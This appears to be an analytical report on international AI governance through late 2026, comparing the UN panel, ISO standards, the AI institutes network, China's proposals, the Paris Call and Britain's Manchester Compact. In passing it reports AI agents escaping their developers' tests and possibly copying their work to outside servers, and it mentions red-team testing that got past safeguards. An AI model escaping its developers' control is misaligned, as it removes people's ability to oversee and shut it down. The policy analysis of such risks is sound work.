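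In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual global dialogue on AI. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. Each year they summarise existing research on non-military AI, without prescribing policy. Governments then discuss the findings at the dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

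The Assembly approved the panel's 40 experts, including two Americans and two Chinese, in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and only Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, so none of the other four allies sided with Washington. The United States objected to the UN having such a role at all.

The Security Council is the only UN body that could bind both the United States and China. But the United States, Britain and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council could enforce only an agreement that the US and Chinese governments had already reached. The Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, two days before Presidents Trump and Xi finished their talks in Washington.

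### A standard from both sides

Engineers from these countries have found it easier to agree than their diplomats have. Since 2017 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC, has written international standards for AI. The American standards institute runs its secretariat, and China's national body takes part and votes on the same terms as those of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

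A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each country has one vote, so neither China nor the United States can block a standard alone, and the Five Eyes could not pass one by themselves.

The committee published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, in December 2023, and China later issued it as a national standard. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their likely effects on people, make someone responsible for each system, keep records, and correct problems that its audits reveal. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. A hospital in Leeds could therefore ask an American and a Chinese supplier for the same certificate.

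The certificate covers a company's procedures. A developer can follow all of them and still release a model that helps people break into networks, because the standard doesn't limit what a model may be able to do. The allies and China had a commercial reason to agree on the standard, since companies that sell abroad would rather satisfy one set of rules than several. They have no such reason to agree on a limit that would keep a profitable model off the market.

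### The network of AI institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. New Zealand had no such institute. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), China had none at the time either, but had committed to establishing one. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions presented a joint body meant to deal with foreign institutes, but it did not join the network.

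In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a fairly accurate description of its work.

Their joint exercises used models that were already public. In the first, in 2024, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in set-up could change the score. The second, published in June 2025, tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be a little weaker outside English. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive data. Settings such as the number of attempts allowed again affected the results, and people had to check the automatic grading because it made mistakes.

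These findings matter whenever one government has to judge another's test results. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will usually report a failure, while one that allows ten has a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If one institute were in Beijing and the other in London, each might suspect the other of dishonesty. The network's members can settle such a difference by comparing settings, but China is not a member.

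### China's alternative

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi Jinping repeated the proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. The stated aims were to coordinate rules and to help developing countries share in the technology. These aims fit Wu's argument at Bletchley that every country has an equal right to AI.

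Xi returned to the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, where he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks, so it is doubtful that this success frightened Washington into opening the US-China AI dialogue, as Chinese state media and commentators claimed.

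A partner country may gain cheap models, training for its engineers and a voice in meetings that the G7 would not invite it to. China gains support for its positions at the UN and customers for its companies. The partnerships probably do much less for safety, because few countries in the Global South have a developer near the frontier. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, accuses the United States of using its AI talks to write global rules for its own benefit, though American officials could make much the same complaint about Shanghai.

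### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, and presented a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It is separate from the 2025 Paris summit statement and more specific about frontier models.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first six governments to sign. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The United States, Australia, New Zealand and China are on neither list. The declaration was still open to new signatories, so Australia and New Zealand may only have been delayed.

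The US government chose not to sign the Paris Call, although Bessent joined the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

The signatories promised to:

- build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control;
- publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format;
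- share timely information about serious hacking and AI control incidents;
- protect employees who report dangers.

The developers also promised to have ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. That promise would have been relevant to the agents that escaped from their developers' tests in summer 2026. But it covers only operations within the developer's control, and an escaped agent may have copied its work to someone else's server.

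Some of the commitments are weak. Developers support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the governments agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but have not yet decided to build one. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak, and that the signatories had agreed on no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, though the Dutch version is slightly stronger than the Canadian version of the day before, because it adds "verification" to the matters needing urgent results.

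### The Manchester Compact

Britain's plan is more ambitious because it needs both Washington and Beijing to sign. In September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the prime minister was offering Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI companies were using their models to build the next ones. He also quoted a warning from AISI that it is "highly uncertain" how far this will go, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

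*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for what Burnham calls the Manchester Compact. People should be able to control AI and notice when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI was to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December.

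The principle of human control should be the easiest to agree on, since Xi had used almost the same words in Shenzhen eleven days earlier. Independent checks will be much harder to agree on, because China would have to let outsiders examine how its companies manage risk, and Trump would have to accept international expectations of American companies, which he told the Shenzhen meeting he opposed.

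Britain has also accepted language that Washington can use against the plan. In September, G20 ministers met in North Carolina and called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", in a statement published by the US Department of Commerce. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all 20 countries had agreed to it, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The accompanying principles, which the G20 Research Group reproduces, begin with support for research and private investment. In the sentence on sovereignty, the ministers also allowed for "engagement in international discussions". Burnham can cite that to justify holding talks, but it gives him little help in asking for a commitment.

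The G20 acts by consensus, so one refusal could reduce the compact to a general statement. New Zealand is not a member and would need an invitation. Enikos (2026), a Greek news site relaying a Politico report, also mentions pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable.

G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). On 23 November 2026, Al Jazeera reported, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. That deadline falls four days before the summit. The two efforts could help each other if G20 members took an agreed text to the UN. But a reluctant government could also argue in each forum that the other is more suitable.

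Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. If disagreement between Washington and Beijing stalls the G20 talks, British developers could continue to operate without that law.

### Small trusted groups or rules that include China?

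Supporters of small groups can argue that they move faster. Governments agreed in Seoul to create the network of AI institutes, and within six months its members had formed it and run a joint test. In September 2024, world leaders agreed to set up the UN scientific panel, but it had no members for seventeen months. Small groups can also share more. AISI could tell a close partner how it got past a model's safeguards, but it could hardly tell 190 governments.

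The comparison slightly favors the small groups because the institutes' staff could test a public model without a vote. Small groups move fast on work their members already want to do. The Paris Call was also quick to produce, but its signatories set no risk limits.

Some proposals would make the group even smaller. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, suggests that a partnership of "bridge powers" could build frontier models. It starts from the premise that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. If that is right, an agreement without the United States would leave out more of that capacity than one without China. The Paris Call partly fills this gap because American companies signed it, but they could withdraw, and no Chinese developer signed.

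The argument for including China is strongest for limits on what companies may release. Suppose the Paris Call governments banned the release of any model that can take over a company's network by itself. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking. If that gap held and China had no similar rule, the ban would delay public access by about half a year, and then anyone could download a Chinese equivalent. The ban would still have some value, because defenders could use the delay to fix their software.

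China's absence matters less for precautions that AI companies take inside their own laboratories. If OpenAI can shut down an agent that escapes from a test, a port in Shanghai is safer whether or not Chinese companies can do the same. The allies therefore lose nothing by agreeing on such measures first.

Belfield proposes global bodies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, together with an American-led partnership of allies. Governments have combined the two approaches before. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes all of the Five Eyes, adopted AI principles in May 2019. Within weeks, the G20 countries, including China, endorsed principles drawn from them. But those principles contained no verifiable commitments.

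A testing standard would require more, and Chinese experts have already objected to joining reviews that the United States designed alone. China would therefore be more likely to accept the British institute's proposed standards if Chinese engineers could amend them before they are final, as they could with ISO/IEC 42001. Burnham has allowed one year, but ISO standards typically take about three.
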